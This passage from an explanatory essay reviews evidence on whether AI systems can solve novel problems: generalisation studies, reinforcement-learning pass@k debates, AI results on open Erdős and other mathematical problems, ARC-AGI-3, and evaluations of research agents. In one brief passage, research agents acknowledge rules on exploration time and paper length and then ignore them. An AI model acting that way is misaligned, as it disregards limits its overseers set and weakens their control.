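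On the exploratory axis in *OMEGA*, the test problems were harder versions of the practice problems. A model that had counted rectangles in an octagon, for instance, had to count them in a twelve-sided figure. This is similar to making problems longer, because the method stays the same but takes more work. The average gain was 38 percentage points on familiar problems and 19 on moderately harder ones, according to a summary also called *OMEGA* (Dziri, 2025). Gains on the harder versions varied widely, with 53 points on logic puzzles but only 8 in geometry. For greatest common divisors, accuracy on the fifth level was 3% both before and after training on the four lowest levels.

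In the compositional tests, the model trained on two skills separately and then faced problems that needed both. It often learned the separate skills well. For example, its score on problems about rotated polygons rose by nearly 70 percentage points from 13%. But its scores on the combined problems mostly rose by 6 points or less, and problems that joined greatest common divisors with the roots of polynomials showed no improvement. The two most successful pairs of skills gained 7.5 and 15 points. When Sun and colleagues replaced one skill in such a pair with a neighbouring one, much of the gain disappeared, which suggests that the model combines skills more easily when they are closely related.

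The transformative axis requires a new strategy. In one training problem, the model solves

−36x³ + 272x² − 412x − 240 = 0.

The standard tactic is to list all fractions whose numerator divides 240 and whose denominator divides 36, and try them in turn. This soon finds x = 5. The test problem looks similar:

x⁵ + 10x³ + 20x − 4 = 0.

No fraction solves this equation, so the list doesn't help. But substituting x = t − 2/t makes most terms cancel, leaving t⁵ − 32/t⁵ = 4. This is a quadratic in t⁵ with solutions 8 and −4, which give x ≈ 0.196. After training, the model's scores on problems of this type stayed low, often at zero. Its score on one group of problems rose 10 points, but only because the old tactic still worked on the easier problems in that group. On the test versions of one kind of matrix problem, training lowered the model's score by 30 points, from about 70%. Practice had apparently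 strengthened the wrong habit, much as it did for the volunteers in Luchins's water jar experiment.

Sun and colleagues also tested four stronger models without further training: DeepSeek-R1, Claude 3.7 Sonnet, o3-mini and o4-mini. All four did well on the simplest levels, but their scores fell towards zero on the highest. These models date from early 2025 and much more capable ones have replaced them, so their scores are a poor guide to what large systems can combine today. Results from a 7-billion-weight model trained on 1,000 practice problems are an even poorer guide. Of the axes, harder versions were the easiest to reach and new strategies the hardest, and this order is more interesting than the scores. It is also uncertain, because the tests for a new strategy may have contained harder problems.

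### Spreading errors and misleading clues

One proposed reason for these failures is that a language model writes one token at a time, and each token becomes part of the input for the next. If every step of a solution succeeded independently 99% of the time, 20 steps would succeed 82% of the time and 40 steps 67%. The route-finding models did worse than this calculation would predict from their success on the halves. A mistake, or an unusually long answer, gives a model an input that was rare or absent in its training data, which makes the next mistake more likely. Tong and colleagues call this recursive instability.

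Reasoning at length can help a model correct its mistakes, but it can also lead the model to abandon a right answer. In about 38% of its wrong answers to the simplest OMEGA problems, DeepSeek-R1 had reached the correct result earlier in its reasoning. Arithmetic errors don't explain every failure in long solutions. As matrix problems grew larger, the share of DeepSeek-R1's reasoning spent on calculation fell from about 65% to below 40%, while the share spent on guessing the answer rose. The calculations it did carry out were, if anything, more accurate on the larger matrices.

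The other proposed mechanism is a shortcut, a rule that works on the training examples for the wrong reason. Suppose the most recent software change caused every incident an agent trained on. Blaming the latest change would then fit the data as well as tracing the cause, and it is much simpler. An agent that learned this rule would do very well on similar incidents but fail when an older change was the cause.

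Yang and colleagues studied how such shortcuts arise in step-by-step reasoning. Normally, a model solving part of a problem has everything written so far in its context. If an earlier result happens to equal the final answer throughout the training data, the model can learn to copy that result instead of doing the calculation. The researchers compared this with a recursive model, which opens a fresh, empty context for each subproblem and passes only the answer back. To work out add(square(double(2)), 1), for example, one instance doubles 2 and returns 4, and the instance that squares the 4 receives it without the steps that produced it.

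The ordinary model matched the recursive model on problems from the training distribution once it had enough data. But its accuracy collapsed on calculations only modestly longer than those in training, while the recursive model stayed accurate on much longer ones. Yang and colleagues also prove that an ordinary model can be perfect on complete calculations from the training distribution and still fail when given one of the subproblems on its own.

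The proof assumes a learner that always picks the shortest rule consistent with its examples, which idealises how neural networks learn. It also assumes that the answer to a subproblem depends only on that subproblem's description, which is true of arithmetic but not of many incidents. Hiding irrelevant context helps only if somebody can tell in advance what is irrelevant. If a harness gave the web shop's payment delays to one instance of the model and its price lookups to another, the interaction that caused the slowdown would appear in neither instance's context.

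### When step-by-step reasoning should carry over

Theory also gives some reason to hope that a system can complete a chain of steps it has never seen, as long as each step is familiar. A chain can fail only if some step goes wrong after all the earlier steps went right, so its chance of failing is at most the sum of the steps' failure rates, each measured when the earlier steps are correct. For example, if each of twenty steps fails 0.5% of the time, the chain fails at most 10% of the time.

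Liang, Yuan and Zhou (2026), in *Understanding the Out-of-Distribution Generalization of Chain-of-Thought Reasoning in LLMs*, prove a version of this for the kind of loss that language models are trained on. In one example, a model has learned to translate from English to French and from French to German, but has never seen English paired with German. It can combine the two skills by writing down the French sentence first. Their bound multiplies the sum of the step losses by a constant factor that depends on how many tokens each step takes, but not on the number of steps. The sum can still grow with every step, and Liang and colleagues construct a task in which it does.

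A separate part of the error comes from limited data. With T steps and n examples per step, this part grows roughly as √(T/n), because the same model handles every step and can learn from all the examples together. A chain of 100 steps therefore has about twice as much of this error as a chain of 25, instead of four times as much.

All this depends on two demanding assumptions. The text the model sees at each step must contain everything the next step requires, and the inputs to each step must follow the same distribution as in training. When the second assumption fails, the bound gains a term for every step. That term is the largest difference, over all the models that training could have produced, between the average loss on the step's training inputs and the average loss on its inputs in the new task. The gap between L(P) and L(Q) can therefore reappear at every step.

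These assumptions help reconcile results that seem to conflict. In experiments by Liang and colleagues, models that wrote out their steps extended from short chains to longer ones, while models that answered directly did not. Keeping an explicit record of the current state was crucial. The route-finding models wrote only compass directions, so they had to work out their position from the whole string of moves, which may be part of why they failed on long routes. The model that Yang and colleagues saw collapse did write out its steps, but it had learned to rely on surrounding text that changed as the calculations grew, so its inputs were no longer familiar.

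For the web shop, the theory gives a reason to expect an agent to succeed on a new combination when it can break that combination into ordinary steps and record what it finds. This reason doesn't apply to an agent that lacks the list of the week's changes.

### Does reinforcement learning add abilities?

Reinforcement learning might fill gaps left by pretraining. A model that practises on problems while a verifier checks its answers could in principle discover solutions that appear nowhere in its training text, as programs trained by reinforcement learning have found new strategies in Go. Researchers disagree about whether language models discover new solutions this way or only become more likely to produce ones they could already find.

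The dispute turns on a measure called pass@k. A model makes k attempts at a problem, and the problem counts as solved if at least one attempt is correct. If attempts are independent and each succeeds with probability p, then

pass@k = 1 − (1 − p)^k.

Averaged over a set of problems, pass@1 is ordinary accuracy, and pass@k for a large k estimates the share of problems the model can solve at all. Pass@k does not measure reliability, meaning whether the model succeeds every time.

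Before reinforcement learning, a model might solve problem A in 10% of attempts and problem B in 1%. Afterwards, it might solve A in 80% of attempts but never solve B.

| | Before | After |
|---|---|---|
| pass@1 | 5.5% | 40% |
| pass@8 | 32% | 50% |
| pass@256 | 96% | 50% |

The trained model is far better with one attempt. From 18 attempts onwards, the original model is ahead, because it occasionally solves B.

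Yue, Chen and colleagues (2025), in *Does Reinforcement Learning Really Incentivize Reasoning Capacity in LLMs*, tested models with 7 to 32 billion weights on mathematics, programming and problems with pictures. Reinforcement learning raised pass@1 in all three areas, but with tens or hundreds of attempts the base models caught up with the trained models and then overtook them. On one set of mathematical questions, the largest base model solved about 9% more of the problems than its trained version at 128 attempts. In another experiment, pass@1 on the training problems rose from 26.1% to 42.5% while pass@256 fell. The base models could also solve nearly all the problems that their trained versions could.

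A base model given hundreds of attempts might get answers right by guessing. To check this, Yue and colleagues read its solutions to hard questions that it had answered correctly less than 5% of the time. For 24 of the 25 questions in one set, at least one solution used valid reasoning. Lucky guesses also cannot explain the programming results, because each answer has to pass a series of tests.

The usual training method offers a plausible cause. The model makes a group of attempts at each problem, and the algorithm gives each attempt an advantage:

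advantage = (reward − group average) / standard deviation of the group's rewards.

If two of eight attempts are right, each right one gets an advantage of about +1.73 and each wrong one about −0.58, and training makes the right ones more likely. If all eight fail, every reward equals the average, so every advantage is zero. Problem B, with a 1% success rate, would produce such a group 92% of the time. Cai, Fang and colleagues (2026), in *Curriculum Reinforcement Learning Can Incentivize Reasoning Capacity in LLMs*, point out that the model gets no signal from the very problems that would extend its abilities. *Self-Evolution Reasoner* (2026) describes the same stagnation and adds that all the steps of an attempt share one reward, so the algorithm cannot distinguish good steps from bad ones.

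Other results fit the view that reinforcement learning mostly brings out what a model has already learned. Tong and colleagues report that in their route-finding study, published at the 2026 International Conference on Learning Representations, reinforcement learning never beat the best model that had learned directly from examples. They caution that shortest routes are easy to compute, whereas reinforcement learning should help most where good answers are hard to find but easy to check. Dziri mentions other researchers' finding that Qwen models improved by more than ten points even when the rewards were random or wrong. Such rewards cannot teach a method, so the improvement must have come from something the models had already learned.

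However, Cai and colleagues cite studies in which longer and more carefully controlled reinforcement learning extended what a model could solve, and others in which judging the reasoning as well as the final answer brought benefits. In their own method, they first find problems that the model solves rarely or not at all in 256 attempts. They then train it on a stronger model's worked solutions to about 20 of these, continue with reinforcement learning, and repeat the cycle three times. Across five models of 7 or 8 billion weights, this raised average pass@256 by 9.8 percentage points over the base models, while ordinary reinforcement learning lowered it by 0.5 points.

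This shows that training which includes reinforcement learning can widen the range of problems a model can solve, but it only partly answers Yue and colleagues. They had already found that a smaller model gains new abilities by learning from a stronger model's solutions, and here too a teacher supplied the missing ideas. Still, it is striking that so few solutions were enough, much as a few slightly longer examples did more than many short ones in the route-finding result.

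The disagreement is partly about what counts as a new ability. A language model gives almost any text some tiny probability, so with enough attempts it would eventually write any proof, as Yue and colleagues acknowledge. A problem solved once in 1,000 attempts has a pass@256 of 23%. If training raises its success rate to one in 100, pass@256 becomes 92%. Researchers could call that either a new ability or an old one made more likely, and pass@k alone cannot show which is right. All these experiments also used small open models, so they don't show what happens when a company trains a far larger model on far more problems.

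For somebody deciding whether to supervise an agent, the number of attempts it gets matters more than whether its ability is new. An agent repairing a live database may get only one attempt, since a wrong fix can itself do damage, so raising its chance of success from 10% to 80% is a real gain. If the agent had a copy of the shop and a test that measures loading times, it could safely try hundreds of fixes, and even a model that finds the right one only once in 100 attempts would be useful.

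## Open mathematical problems as a test of novelty

The models in those experiments were small, and the researchers already knew the answers to the problems they set. Mathematics offers a harder test for the largest models because it has many unsolved problems. A model cannot recall a complete solution to an open problem from its training data or find one by searching, unless the problem only seems to be open. In October 2025, for example, GPT-5 found forgotten papers that had solved problems thought to be open.

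Solutions to open problems are hard to check. Experts can need months to referee a long proof, and a language model can write a wrong one that reads well. Lean, a programming language for proofs, helps with this. A small program at its core checks that every step follows from the axioms or from results already proved. Lean can therefore verify a proof exactly, but somebody still has to confirm that the formal statement matches the problem mathematicians had in mind. Lean also doesn't assess originality, so experts have to judge where a solution lies between copying and original research.

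### From obscure problems to a new connection

In January 2026, the Erdős problems that AI systems solved were mostly the easier ones on Thomas Bloom's list. Problem 728 was solved early that month. The Decoder's *GPT-5.2 Pro solves another Erdős problem* dates the first autonomous solution that Terence Tao confirmed to 4 January. Neel Somani then used GPT-5.2 Pro to solve problem 281, in number theory. Earlier proofs may have influenced the model, but Tao considered its proof "rather different". The article also describes a database in which Paata Ivanisvili and Mehmet Mars Seven track attempts on Erdős problems, with a success rate of one to two percent.

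In April, GPT-5.4 Pro took about 80 minutes to find a solution to problem 1196. According to The Decoder's *OpenAI's GPT-5.4 Pro reportedly solves a longstanding open Erdős math problem*, Tao saw in the solution a previously undescribed link between the study of how whole numbers break into prime factors and the theory of Markov processes, random processes whose next step depends only on their present state. He thought the link could matter well beyond this problem. Both theories were well known, so the solution recombined existing ideas, but in a way that specialists had missed for years.

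### The unit distance conjecture

On 20 May, OpenAI announced that an internal model had disproved a conjecture Erdős made in 1946. It concerns the largest possible number of pairs exactly one unit apart among n points in the plane. In a square grid with unit spacing, nearly every point has four such partners, which makes about 2n pairs. Erdős did better by shrinking the grid. The distance 5 occurs in twelve directions on a grid, four along the lines and eight because 3² + 4² = 5². If the grid shrinks until 5 becomes 1, most points have twelve partners, and there are about 6n pairs. In larger grids some distances occur in even more directions, and the number of pairs reaches at least

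n^(1 + c/log log n)

for some constant c. The extra term in the exponent shrinks towards zero as n grows, and Erdős believed that this would happen with any arrangement. The model found arbitrarily large sets of points with at least n^(1 + δ) pairs, where δ is a fixed positive number.

*Remarks on the disproof of the unit distance conjecture* (Alon, Bloom and colleagues, 2026) gives a shorter version of the proof, followed by a comment from each of the nine mathematicians. In this version δ is about 6 × 10⁻³⁸, which is tiny but enough to refute the conjecture.

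The new idea is a replacement for the grid. Each grid point stands for a complex number a + bi, where a and b are whole numbers. Number theorists know larger systems of this kind, whose members need four, six or more whole-number coordinates. The natural generalisation is to choose one such system and take more and more of its members. Will Sawin, one of the nine, explains that this only reproduces Erdős's bound, whichever system one chooses, so it gives no reason to try a sequence of systems. The model nevertheless tried a sequence, keeping the size of the members fixed and letting the number of coordinates grow without limit. Mathematicians had already built suitable sequences for other purposes, and had used a counting step much like the model's. Alon and colleagues describe the growing number of coordinates as a novel ingredient.

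Mathematicians differ on how original the proof is. Arul Shankar thinks it shows that current models can have "original ingenious ideas" and carry them out. Timothy Gowers would have recommended the paper without hesitation to the *Annals of Mathematics*, one of the field's leading journals. But he was relieved that the model had found a counterexample rather than a proof of the conjecture, which he thinks would have required a major new idea. He suggests measuring a proof's difficulty by the shortest series of hints from which an expert could reconstruct it. He thinks the series for this proof would be fairly short, starting with the advice to look for a counterexample.

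Melanie Matchett Wood believes that the experts who studied the model's proof could have found a counterexample themselves in about the same time if someone had gathered them to look for one. Jacob Tsimerman had looked, and he considered systems with a growing number of coordinates, but these are hard to control and often lead nowhere. He warns against calling a proof obvious once it is finished. According to Bloom, the discovery needed a good mathematician who worked on the problem at length, doubted Erdős's belief, persisted with other number systems and knew the relevant theory. Few people met all four conditions, but the model combined wide knowledge with great persistence.

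A later experiment suggests that other models could also have found the idea. *Stellar Colosseum* (2026) describes a harness that runs many agents on one problem over several rounds and passes on what they learn. The paper reports that Gemini 3.1 Pro, which was available before OpenAI's announcement, found the central structure of the solution in this harness without internet access. However, the people who ran the experiment already knew that the conjecture was false, so they knew that the problem was worth the effort.

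### Tao's objections

In July, Levent Alpöge posted a counterexample to the Jacobian conjecture in three dimensions, a problem about polynomials, and said he had found it using Claude Fable 5. On 1 August, OpenAI announced ten results by an internal version of GPT-6 Astra, including solutions to three more Erdős problems. Mint's *OpenAI's unreleased Astra AI solves 10 maths problems researchers couldn't crack* gives the cost as about $2,000 in tokens. OpenAI's staff helped prepare the manuscripts and formal proofs, and the company said the mathematical arguments came from the model. Bloom rated these results above the unit distance counterexample, according to SiliconANGLE (2026), which noted that none had been peer reviewed.

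Tao (2026), in *Mathematics in the age of AI*, raises four objections to such announcements as evidence of what AI can do.

- Reporting bias: people announce successes but not failures. Noam Brown of OpenAI did say that the company had tried other major problems without success, as the blogger thezvi, in *OpenAI's Unreleased Model Astra Solves Ten Major Open Mathematics Problems*, records.
- Cost: developers often leave out the number of attempts and the computing power they used.
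- Human help: readers can't tell how far people steered the model. In OpenAI's *First Proof submissions*, about an earlier set of problems, the company says that staff sometimes suggested retrying strategies that had looked fruitful, and for some problems chose the best of several attempts.
- Contamination: it is often unclear how much of a solution was already in the literature.

### FrontierMath Erdős

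In September, the research organisation Epoch AI published a benchmark that deals with most of this. Bloom chose 68 conjectures from the 652 problems then open on his site, aiming for the most interesting and difficult. Each would merit a paper in a high-level journal if a person solved it. They are much harder than a typical Erdős problem, so scores on them aren't comparable with January's one to two percent.

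Each model gets one attempt per conjecture, with a limit of $300 and 72 hours of working time. It can run programs and consult a collection of 476,000 mathematics papers dated up to 2022, but it has no internet access or human help. It must prove or disprove the conjecture in Lean. A separate program then checks that the proof addresses exactly the stated conjecture and adds no assumptions.

A pre-release version of GPT-6 Astra solved two of the 68 problems (3%). GPT-5.6 Sol, GPT-5.5, Claude Fable 5.1 and Claude Fable 5 solved none. The harness metered Astra at about half its real prices, so its failed attempts actually cost more than $500 each. Adamczewski and Bloom left out a third solution, which cost $405, because of the same error.

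Two successes against none would be weak evidence that Astra is better at mathematics, but Epoch gave it further attempts, with larger budgets and other settings. These extra attempts don't count towards the 3%. The table covers all attempts, including those from the official run.

| Problem | Result | Solved in | Cost of each solution |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | disproved | 2 of 4 attempts | $405 and $1,384 |
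| 74 | disproved | 6 of 6 attempts | $47 to $271 |
| 126 | proved | 4 of 4 attempts | $154 to $249 |
| 548 | proved | 1 of 3 attempts | $363 |
| 571 | proved | 1 of 3 attempts | $617 |

Astra solved two problems every time and three others some of the time. It completed 172 attempts at 56 of the remaining problems and failed every time. The attempts cost over $220,000 in total.

Problem 1, which dates from 1931, is an example. The goal is to find n whole numbers such that every selection of them has a different sum, while keeping the largest number as small as possible. The powers of two 1, 2, 4 and 8 work, and the largest is half of 2⁴. The numbers 3, 5, 6 and 7 also work, and their largest is 7 rather than 8. Erdős asked whether the largest number must always be at least some fixed fraction of 2ⁿ. The best earlier construction reduced the fraction to about 0.22. Astra proved that it can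 be as small as one likes, but did not show how many numbers this takes.

The repeated solutions are also some evidence against recall. On a first reading, Adamczewski and Bloom found three distinct arguments among the six disproofs of problem 74 and three among the four proofs of problem 126. A model reproducing a stored proof would more likely have given the same one each time.

The benchmark addresses Tao's objections about reporting bias, cost and human help by reporting every official attempt and giving every model the same budget and no guidance. It also allows a fair comparison between models, which Adamczewski and Bloom add as a fifth requirement. It only partly addresses contamination. Nobody had published a solution to any of the 68 problems by August 2026, so the models could not have recalled one, but they could have assembled a solution from published pieces.

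The scores may also understate what the models can do, because a model has to find an argument and then translate it into Lean. Epoch AI's *Announcing FrontierMath Erdős* (2026) gives the example of the unit distance proof, which took 18 pages in ordinary mathematical language and 1.2 million lines in Lean. Most of those lines derive a deep theorem that the 18-page version could cite.

### OpenAI's 722 manuscripts

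On 6 October, OpenAI published 722 manuscripts by another unreleased model, in 372 groups of related results. The company had given the model about 4,000 problems. If each group answered one problem, that would be 9%, but this isn't a proper success rate. The company published only the results it judged significant enough, according to IBTimes Australia's *OpenAI Releases 722 AI-Written Math Papers Claiming Hundreds of Breakthroughs*. One published result is a weaker version of the Riemann hypothesis, the most famous open problem about prime numbers.

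The release partly answers Tao. OpenAI disclosed how many problems it had tried and said that a result took, on average, about three hours of ChatGPT Pro's computing time. IBTimes Australia, citing *Scientific American*, reports that OpenAI did not publish its prompts, but thezvi, in *New Math from OpenAI*, quotes a line that instructs the model to resolve each problem even if it is "open". Outsiders can't repeat the experiment without the model. In Engadget's *OpenAI just posted hundreds more results on major math problems*, the mathematician Andrew Sutherland advises treating claims that one agent solved a problem in one go as unverified until outsiders can repeat the work.

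Checks have already revealed mistakes. OpenAI withdrew three manuscripts the next day after a sign error was found in a proof, and revised fourteen others, according to Techno-Science's *An AI produces 719 novel mathematical proofs*. About 42% of the main results had a Lean version at that point, but thezvi notes that the three withdrawn manuscripts had none. Until specialists have checked the rest, the safest evidence comes from results that have passed Lean and whose formal statements someone has compared with the original problems.

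A model could also solve an open problem by recall if it had seen somebody's unpublished solution. In September, OpenAI announced that a model had solved the Navier–Stokes problem, a famous question about the equations of fluid flow. Hindustan Times' *AI Solved One Math Problem and Everyone Freaked Out* reports that an academic then suggested the model might have drawn on his unpublished work, which OpenAI denies.

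The October release solved many of Bloom's 68 conjectures at once. Adamczewski and Bloom's benchmark has a public list of solutions from any source, which showed 17 by 29 October and still 17 on 23 November. These include the five that Astra had solved in Epoch's own attempts by September. The count of 17 is not a benchmark score, because outside solvers may have used any budget, any number of attempts and any amount of human help. But it shows that the 3% quickly became a poor guide to what the strongest systems could achieve. None of the models Epoch had evaluated were trained on data recent enough to include any of the solutions, though later models may be.

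### Problems that only their authors had solved

The First Proof project instead tests novelty with unpublished problems, contributed by mathematicians who solved them in their own research. The organisers therefore know that each problem has a solution of moderate length, and no model can have read that solution.

For the second round, *First Proof Second Batch* (Abouzaid, Srivastava and colleagues, 2026) tested ChatGPT 5.5 Pro and three academic harnesses on ten problems, without human help. About 30 experts graded the solutions without knowing which system had written them. On seven of the ten problems, at least one of the four systems received a passing grade, meaning its solution had no errors or only minor ones. The best single system got six or seven basically right, according to Scientific American's *AI scores a ‘C–’ on its hardest math test yet*. The organisers had chosen problems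 that several slightly weaker models failed to solve in 30 minutes, so the test left out the easiest cases.

The referees' comments are more informative about novelty than the total is. One system solved a problem about random processes with an approach that differed from the human solution and impressed the referees. No system made substantial progress on a problem in metric geometry. Three systems solved a problem in discrete geometry by adapting a proof that the problem's contributor had published for a similar question. Several solutions to this problem borrowed his wording and labels without citing him. Abouzaid and colleagues observe that the systems tended to do best when a problem resembled published work. They also found that the solutions were often meticulous about routine steps and vague about the hardest ones.

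The systems had improved by the third round, in October. First Proof (2026) reports that GPT-6 Astra answered 7 of 10 new problems correctly for $36, and that ProofCouncil, an academic harness built on Astra and other models, answered 9 for $1,888. A system built on the open model Kimi K3 answered none. Each problem received at least one correct solution. The problems were new and the scoring had changed, so the rise from the second round is only a rough measure of progress.

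### What remains of premise 1

Astra has produced verified solutions to mathematical problems that had no published solution, so AI systems can do more in mathematics than retrieve known solutions. First Proof provides similar evidence for ordinary research questions. The comments on the unit distance proof show continuing disagreement about how much of this work recombines known ideas and how much counts as a new method. This dispute matters less for supervision than it may seem, because handling unfamiliar incidents mostly requires recombination.

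Premise 1 is the weaker claim that systems do worse as problems move away from their training distribution. The mathematical results do not refute this. The referees observed that systems did best on problems close to published work, which supports the premise, although such problems may simply be easier.

Mathematics is a favourable case for AI, however. A Lean statement contains everything that defines the problem, whereas the cause of the web shop's second slowdown lies partly in changes that the agent may never see. A wrong proof uses only computing time, so a company can pose thousands of problems and keep the answers that pass. When an agent's attempt fails on a live database, the effects remain. Exact checking also makes training easier. Success in mathematics is therefore weaker evidence of how well AI will do work that has no verifier.

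AI results on open mathematical problems are still evidence against the common explanation that models need human supervision because they can't solve novel problems. *Calabi-Yau at 50* (2026) argues that trust in mathematics is moving from human referees to the proof checker Lean. Where that happens, nobody has to watch the model look for a proof, however new the problem is. People still have to check that the formal statement is the right one, and they may want to understand the proof. So novelty alone doesn't make a supervisor necessary, as long as an exact check can catch failures before they do harm. Models have also combined ideas from distant branches of mathematics, so an agent that fails to connect a pricing change with a payment change can probably combine two facts. It more likely lacked information, had too few safe attempts, or failed at something it can usually do.

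## Unfamiliar tasks and goals that are hard to check

Unlike open conjectures, many unfamiliar tasks have rules that can be learned only by starting work. An engineer who inherits an undocumented payment system, for example, has to send it test orders and watch what happens. Adaptation means learning how an unfamiliar task works while carrying it out. Generalisation is broader. A model that multiplies two new numbers generalises without adapting, because nothing it encounters changes how it multiplies. An agent adapts if it discovers by experiment how the payment system handles a late reply and plans around it.

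### Intelligence as efficiency in learning

In *On the Measure of Intelligence* (2019), the computer scientist François Chollet bases his definition of intelligence on this difference. He defines intelligence as how efficiently a system acquires skill over a range of tasks, given its built-in knowledge, its experience and how far the tasks require it to generalise. Skill is only the result of that process. Suppose two players start with the same knowledge and reach the same standard at a new board game, one after ten games and the other after ten million. They are equally skilled, but by Chollet's definition the quick learner is far more intelligent.

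Developers can improve a system's skill at a task by adding training data, so a high score alone is little evidence of how the system will handle a task nobody prepared it for. *Definitional alignment before capability alignment* (2026) objects that benchmarks based on the definition may end up measuring aptitude for one kind of abstract puzzle.

### Learning without changing the weights

A model's weights normally stay fixed in use, so anything it learns during a task has to stay in its context, the text it can handle at once. If the context shows that a command has failed twice, the model can take that into account in its next step, much as if it had learned the fact in training. But the context has limited room, so on long jobs harnesses use compaction, which replaces older parts of the context with a shorter version and loses some details. In *Can AI agents conduct open-ended AI research?*,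 Kirgis, Kapoor and colleagues (2026) gave agents six-day research projects with rules on how long to explore and how long the paper could be. The agents acknowledged the exploration rules early on but later ignored them, and both final papers were too long. Kirgis and colleagues partly blame compaction.

When a task ends, the system loses its context. Continual learning would solve this problem by letting a system keep learning from its work after release and retain what it learns without losing older skills. Changing the weights during a task doesn't achieve this by itself. In a 2024 contest on Chollet's earlier puzzles, the best technique was test-time training, which briefly adjusts a model's weights for each puzzle, but these adjustments typically don't help with the next one.

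Most agents rely on written notes instead, with mixed results. In *Automated Researchers Can Mitigate Well-characterized Alignment Failures*, Chen, Wen and Kirchner (2026) started a fresh session for every attempt and gave each agent a file of what it had already tried. Five agents also shared a forum. Removing the forum cut their improvement on one problem from 23.3% to 17.1% of the maximum, although Chen and colleagues ran each version only once. Kirgis and colleagues cite an Epoch AI experiment in which Claude Opus 4.8, GPT-5.5 and Gemini 3.1 Pro had not improved at a complex board game after 30 attempts, even though they could write down lessons. Notes preserve only what the model chose to record, and the model must then use them well.

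### Games without instructions

ARC-AGI-3 tests adaptation with small, turn-based video games. The player sees a grid of 64 × 64 coloured cells and can press up to five keys, undo a move or select a cell (*ARC-AGI-3*, 2026). Nobody tells the player what the keys do or how to win. The games contain no words, numbers or familiar symbols, and later levels combine what the player learned in earlier ones. The ARC Prize Foundation, which Chollet co-founded, keeps most of the games private so that developers can't train on them.

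Ten members of the public tried each candidate game, and the foundation kept only games that at least two of them finished. Its statement that humans can solve 100% of the games therefore means that each game can be solved by some people, though a typical person might still fail several.

The score measures efficiency in Chollet's sense. If a capable human tester needed h actions for a level and the AI system needed a, the system's score for that level is

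min(1.15, h/a)².

A system that takes twice as many actions as the person scores 25%. The test stops at about five times the human number of actions, where the score would be 4%. Later levels count for more, so the first level of a five-level game is worth one fifteenth of the total. A system that completed only the first level of every such game, in as many actions as the person, would score almost 7%. The best models scored much lower in March 2026, with Claude Opus 4.6 at 0.50%, Gemini 3.1 Pro at 0.40% and GPT-5.4 at 0.20%.

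By September, GPT-6 Astra had reached 62.7% on the Standard harness, the minimal set-up that the foundation uses to compare all models, and 99.9% on the Provider Adapter harness. According to ARC Prize's *OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra on ARC-AGI-3*, the model chooses which notes to carry forward under the Standard harness and loses the rest of its reasoning between moves, while the Provider Adapter harness uses OpenAI's context management, which keeps the model's hidden reasoning and compacts long conversations. Neither harness contains strategies for the games.

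| Reasoning effort | Standard harness | Provider Adapter |
|---|---|---|
| Maximum | 62.7% | 98.6% |
| High | 54.8% | 99.9% |
| Low | 17.5% | 98.0% |
| None | 35.2% | 96.7% |

The weights were the same in both columns, so the gap must come from what the system could retain from one move to the next. The amount of reasoning made a large difference when the Standard harness discarded most of it after each move, and hardly any when the Provider Adapter preserved it. A likely explanation is that Astra had to work out parts of the game repeatedly from its own notes under the Standard harness. The Provider Adapter used 49% fewer tokens on the games that both harnesses solved, which fits this explanation.

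The gap also means that low scores can understate what a model can learn. In July, OpenAI's *How enabling two settings tripled our scores on the ARC-AGI-3 benchmark* (2026) reported that retaining reasoning and turning on compaction had tripled the results of GPT-5.6 Sol, Astra's predecessor. But the model itself has also improved. TNW's *OpenAI’s AGI number came from a harness, not the model* criticises the popular comparison between Astra's 99.9% and Sol's 7.8%, because Sol's figure comes from the Standard harness. The proper comparison is with Astra's 62.7% on that harness, which is still a very large rise.

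Astra's two scores suit different purposes. *Improving Environment-Agnostic Agents* (2026) recommends holding the task description and observations fixed when comparing agents, and the Standard harness does this for models from different companies. The Provider Adapter score is more relevant to deciding whether to trust a system with unfamiliar work, because a customer would use the model with its normal memory features. It is also closer to the conditions of the human testers, who could remember their reasoning from one move to the next.

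A harness can also hide a lack of adaptation if its designers supply the strategy. Before launch, the foundation tried a harness that researchers at Duke University had built around three of the public games. It raised Claude Opus 4.6's score from 0% to 97.1% on a version of one game but left it at 0% on another. The Provider Adapter result is more convincing because the features are general and the scores come from private games. With the adapter, Astra at maximum effort used fewer actions than the median person on 96% of levels.

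Some of this may not have been adaptation. According to *ARC-AGI-3*, developers can generate millions of similar puzzles and train on them, and the foundation believes something like this happened, perhaps unintentionally, with its two earlier benchmarks. Gemini 3 used the correct colour code for those earlier puzzles without being given it. The private ARC-AGI-3 games are deliberately different from the public ones, which makes such preparation harder but does not rule it out.

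The games are also tidier than most work. Their rules never change and nothing moves until the player acts, whereas a web shop keeps taking orders while the agent thinks. ARC Prize itself says the benchmark lacks the complexity and open-endedness of the real world. Still, people can no longer cite these games, as they could in spring, to show that AI systems can't learn an unfamiliar task as they go.

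### The same model with and without a score to raise

Players of ARC-AGI-3 have to work out the goal themselves, but the game can check exactly whether they have won. In open-ended work, the goal is partly unstated and no verifier can determine whether the result is good. For example, a researcher may want to write a paper that colleagues find convincing and important, but be unable to list in advance what would make it so.

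Kirgis and colleagues tested agents on work of this kind using two unpublished papers submitted to NeurIPS, a leading machine-learning conference. One paper was about the personas that language models adopt, and the other was about detecting when a model's input data has shifted away from what the model was built for. The agents received each paper's central question but not its findings, which were also not online. They had six days, $3,000 for model usage, additional computing power for experiments and full web access. The papers' authors then graded the results like conference submissions. Kirgis and colleagues call this method a shadow evaluation.

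The agents, which ran Claude Opus 4.8, did all the engineering. They reviewed the literature, repaired faulty computing environments and ran hundreds of experiments. People stepped in only to fix a bug in the harness, extend the deadline by a day and ask for more readable text. Nine of eleven collaborators had wrongly predicted that the agents would get stuck in technical errors.

The original authors nevertheless rejected both papers, with scores of 2 and 1 out of 6. They considered the agents' first hypotheses reasonable and similar to their own early ideas. But the agents dropped those hypotheses after small, weak experiments. One had planned 42 hours of exploration but settled on a method after five. The other tried a few ways of detecting shifted data, failed, and wrote a paper arguing that no such method could work. The reviewer called that inference "a huge leap". Both agents finished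 with more than half of their model budget unspent.

A further run, with GPT-5.6 Sol in OpenAI's own harness, failed in similar ways. It used real data better but spent its whole $3,000 in just over two days. This makes it less likely that the original harness caused the failures, but the evidence is still narrow. There were only two research questions, the reviewers knew that an AI system had written the papers, and they may have preferred their own approach. Kirgis and colleagues also disclose that some of the core team have publicly doubted that AI will soon improve itself without limit.

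Chen and colleagues, several of them connected with Anthropic, used the same model for research with measurable targets. They chose ten known faults in language models, such as sycophancy (agreeing with a user's mistaken belief). For each fault, five agents searched the literature and proposed ways to retrain a small model. Each training run took about half an hour. A separate program scored the result on three to five benchmarks, and the agents repeated the process for up to 48 hours.

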